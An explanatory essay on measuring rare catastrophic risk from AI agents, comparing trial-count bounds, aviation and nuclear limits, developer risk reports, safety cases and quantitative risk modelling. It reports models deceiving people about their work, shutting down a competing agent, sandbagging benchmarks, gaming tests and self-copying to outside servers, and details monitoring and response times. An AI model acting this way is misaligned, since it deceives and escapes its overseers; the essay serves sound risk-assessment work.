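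By comparison, the 5% risk of error in the bound is a smaller worry when the bound comes from counting. If the assumptions behind the count hold, the true rate is very unlikely to be far above the bound. For example, an agent whose true rate is ten times the bound has about one chance in ten trillion of failing three million independent trials in a row.

### What aviation and nuclear power require

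Other industries set numerical limits on rare disasters. The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

These very different limits can lead to the same yearly risk. The exposures in this table are round figures chosen to show this.

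| Event | Limit | Exposure in a year | Expected events in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of catastrophic aircraft failure | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 10 million flight hours | 0.01 |
| Core damage | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | 100 reactors | 0.01 |
| Success at the server task | 10⁻⁶ per attempt | 10,000 attempts | 0.01 |

The aviation limit applies to each kind of failure separately. An aircraft with 100 possible kinds of catastrophic failure could meet the limit and still have a combined rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

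To demonstrate these rates, engineers use fault trees rather than running whole aircraft or reactors until they fail. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. Where data are missing, the nuclear industry asks experts for estimates. Aircraft designers also have to assume that any single part may fail, however unlikely that is, and show that the aircraft can still land.

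The FAA's 1988 guidance on system safety does not extend the numerical method to software, because the agency considered it infeasible to assess how many errors remain after development and testing. For software, the guidance relies on a disciplined development process instead.

An AI agent is much more like software than like a pump. It has no separate parts with known failure rates, and two of its failures may have the same cause. Unlike a pump, it may also look for a way around the safety system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from September 2026, says that arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power are hard to make for AI because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

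### What AI developers state

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each one required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026 and now publishes regular reports on the risk of catastrophe from its models.

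These reports state their claims with verbal ratings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. It argues that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely", and that if it exists, catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

A verbal rating can show that a risk has risen. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but not negligible in one earlier report, and as very low but higher than before in another. In the August report, it raised the rating for misalignment to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The reasons included controlled tests in which Claude Mythos 5 misled people about its work and shut down a competing agent.

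But verbal estimates can't be combined into a definite risk. If misalignment is "very unlikely" and mitigation is "somewhat likely" to succeed, one reader might take these to mean 5% and 60%, which leaves a 2% chance of unmitigated misalignment. Another might take them to mean 0.1% and 80%, which leaves 0.02%. Both readings are reasonable, but the resulting risks differ by a factor of 100.

Outside reviewers have found problems with the reasoning as well as the wording. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low, partly because of problems with the report's analytical rigour. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their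 review of the August report as relatively lightweight and based only on the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from the stated evidence, but they can't check the evidence itself.

OpenAI's standard is also stated in words rather than numbers. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. OpenAI does not release a model at either level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In August 2026 the company said its safety rules were out of date and that it was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

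OpenAI has since introduced safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. Every research job that runs an agent must also have an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026).

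Under the September guidelines, a safety case for training should include tests of alignment, checks on whether the model recognises or games those tests, containment, monitoring, and a complete account of the remaining risks. Staff have to argue in advance for how the plan could go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist have to approve it. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants OpenAI to count attempts at misbehaviour as incidents even when they are blocked. Counting attempts would also help with estimating rare events, since attempts are more common than successes.

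These requirements make named people responsible for a written argument. However, an evaluator can't determine from a standard of "sufficient" whether to run 3,000 trials or three million. Evaluators can put numbers on a safety case, but this is demanding because small doubts about its separate claims add up.

The Google DeepMind test results described earlier were counts, not probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that the company has begun to use safety cases. It adds that in 2025 the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI set thresholds for a model's capabilities, not for the probability of harm.

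Government bodies may eventually set more specific standards. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes that the institute work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but says the institute isn't trying to impose requirements.

### Building a number from scenarios

Quantitative risk modelling tries to supply the missing probabilities. The December 2025 methodology, from the non-profit SaferAI, estimates the harm from one kind of attack as a product:

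expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The researchers developed it for cyberattacks. They choose a small set of scenarios from the hundreds of possible combinations of attacker, target and method. They split each attack into steps and estimate what each quantity would be without AI, using historical data where they can. Experts then use benchmark tasks to estimate how AI would change each quantity. They give estimates for about five levels of task difficulty, and interpolation supplies the values in between.

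The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers also tried language models as estimators, with prompts describing five different cybersecurity experts. The models' estimates closely followed the trend of one of two groups of human experts. When the models used two similar benchmarks, their estimates of AI's effect differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. That is good agreement for a probability near 50%, but it is too coarse to distinguish a rate of 10⁻⁴ from one of 10⁻⁶.

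To combine the uncertainties, a computer draws a value for each quantity from a distribution fitted to an expert's answers, calculates the resulting harm, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible harm. Simply multiplying the best guesses can badly underestimate the average harm.

Suppose an attack has three steps, and the chance of passing each is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The product of the middle values is one in a million.

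| How the three uncertainties are related | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Ignored: every step set to 1% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Independent of one another | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Identical: all three steps low, middle or high together | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The methodology partly accounts for related errors by taking all the quantities in each draw from the same expert, so an expert who is optimistic about every step stays optimistic throughout the calculation. It can't correct an error that all the experts share.

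For rare events, the question the experts answer is a bigger problem. They imagine a model that solves the chosen task more than nine times in ten and usually fails at anything harder. This description leaves vague how often the model succeeds at harder tasks, including whether it does so once in a million attempts.

As with milestones, the calculation leaves out routes that nobody has listed. Risk modellers normally add a "leak" term for these, but the researchers say they set it to zero for simplicity. They also expect their method to underestimate risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

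Benchmark scores may also be too low, either because evaluators didn't bring out the model's full ability or because the model underperformed on purpose. The researchers note that this error would make the estimates for every scenario too low, and they expect that its probability would outweigh every other input if they included it.

The method is more convincing for harms that happen often. One of its models predicts a substantial rise in a type of ransomware attack once AI systems do very well on a certain benchmark, and security companies should be able to see whether that happens. Predictions about rare catastrophes can't be checked this way. Even thirty years without a certain kind of biological attack would give an upper bound of about 10% a year by the rule of three, and only if conditions stayed the same.

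### Designs that avoid a tiny number

An evaluator can sometimes replace the dangerous task with an easier one. For example, the evaluator could give the agent a rented machine and ask it only to install and start a copy of itself. If every success at the full server task includes success at this part, the full task's success rate can't be higher than the success rate on this part. Researchers call this an inability argument.

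Testing an easier task doesn't by itself reduce the number of trials needed. If the agent fails all 300 trials of the easier task, the upper bound on its success rate at the full task is still 1%. Shorter trials do save time, since three million ten-minute trials take a twelfth as long as three million two-hour ones. To reach a bound of 10⁻⁶ on the full task with 3,000 trials, the evaluator would have to argue that an agent able to do the easy part would still fail the rest at least 999 times in 1,000. As with milestones, the weak assumption is that the dangerous task requires the easier one.

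A developer can keep a safety margin by acting before the danger is close. For example, it could tighten security when an agent first passes half of the steps in 1% of trials, which takes only a few hundred trials to check. It could also test the agent with more computing power than users are likely to buy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies under which developers test models repeatedly during training and before and after release, so that they get warnings in time.

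This assumes that ability doesn't jump past the margin between two tests. Tasks with several steps make such jumps more likely. In the earlier example, the agent passed each of four steps one time in 32 and succeeded about once in a million trials. A new version that passed each step ten times as often would succeed about once in 100 trials. Anthropic's August report lists possible sudden changes with scale among its limitations.

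Staged release lets the developer learn from a small number of real uses before allowing more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a similar approach to training. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

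A clean record at one stage is weak evidence about a much larger stage. After 10,000 uses without a success, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.03%, so the next 100,000 uses could still produce up to 30 successes on average. To keep that average below 0.01 based on the clean record alone, the developer could allow only about 33 more uses. The developer therefore can't rely on staging to prevent the first success, but staging does limit how many follow if the developer notices the first one and can stop in time.

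In OpenAI's monitoring, automated classifiers check the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. This adds about 20% to the computing needed for the model output they monitor. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. Raj reports that a newer control system then stops a job's output within 35 seconds.

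If both half-hours pass in full, a thousand agents running two-hour trials in parallel could finish about 500 more trials before they are stopped. Those extra trials are acceptable if each success does limited and reversible harm. For the server task, even one unnoticed copy on a machine outside the developer's control may be unacceptable.

A developer can also limit attempts directly, by checking identities, restricting accounts or charging more. A hard limit of 100 attempts would make 10⁻⁴ an adequate bound in the opening example. This relies on the weak assumption that each recorded attempt is one attempt by one person through the official service. Attackers can open several accounts, automatic retries can cause many attempts to be recorded as one, and the limit doesn't apply to anyone who has stolen the weights.

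Clubic reports that in April 2026, contractors at a data-labelling company used a flaw to get an access key for an unreleased Anthropic model and had access to the model for two weeks. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had to be told by outsiders.

### Using rough numbers without relying on them

Critics can correct a rough number more easily than a rating of "low". If a developer states that it expects 10,000 attempts a year and a success rate of 10⁻⁶, someone who expects 100,000 attempts can recalculate the yearly risk as 9.5% instead of 1%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds that numerical forecasts are much easier to refute than forecasts of a "significant" increase. If a risk model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't rise at all, the researchers know they have to revise something.

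Numerical estimates also help a developer choose what to do next. Even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100 may show that the number of attempts contributes more uncertainty than any single step of the attack. The developer would then learn more from improving the forecast of the number of attempts than from running more trials.

Basing a release decision on a rough estimate is much riskier. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁶ and a method's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one power of ten, which is more accurate than several of the methods above. If an agent's true rate is ten times the limit, the estimate will still fall below the limit about 16% of the time. If the developer tries three independent versions of the method and reports the lowest result, this rises to 40%. The same agent would almost never pass a test that counted successes over three million trials.

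A threshold also gives the developer a reason to prefer assumptions that give a low estimate. Many of these assumptions depend on judgement, such as how finely to divide a task, which routes to include, and how many attempts to expect. The choice of leak term alone could move the estimate across the threshold.

A wide margin would reduce the problem. With errors of the size assumed here, requiring an estimate at least 44 times below the limit would cut the chance of passing an agent exactly at the limit to 5%. This works only if the method is unbiased and its errors have been measured on similar tasks at similar rates. Nobody has measured those errors for realistic agent tasks, and Højmark and colleagues found no reliable shortcut even at ordinary rates.

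Rough estimates therefore seem well worth publishing, but they seem to be weak grounds for releasing a model. It is safer to use them as a reason to stop, because an underestimate usually does more harm than an overestimate. A release rule can instead rely on things outsiders can count, such as failed trials at a stated budget or the hours experts need to get past the safeguards.

OpenAI based its September 2026 decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra on problems common enough to show up in ordinary testing. According to thezvi's account, the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of deception and of staying within its authorised task. OpenAI didn't need to estimate a one-in-a-million rate to decide against release.
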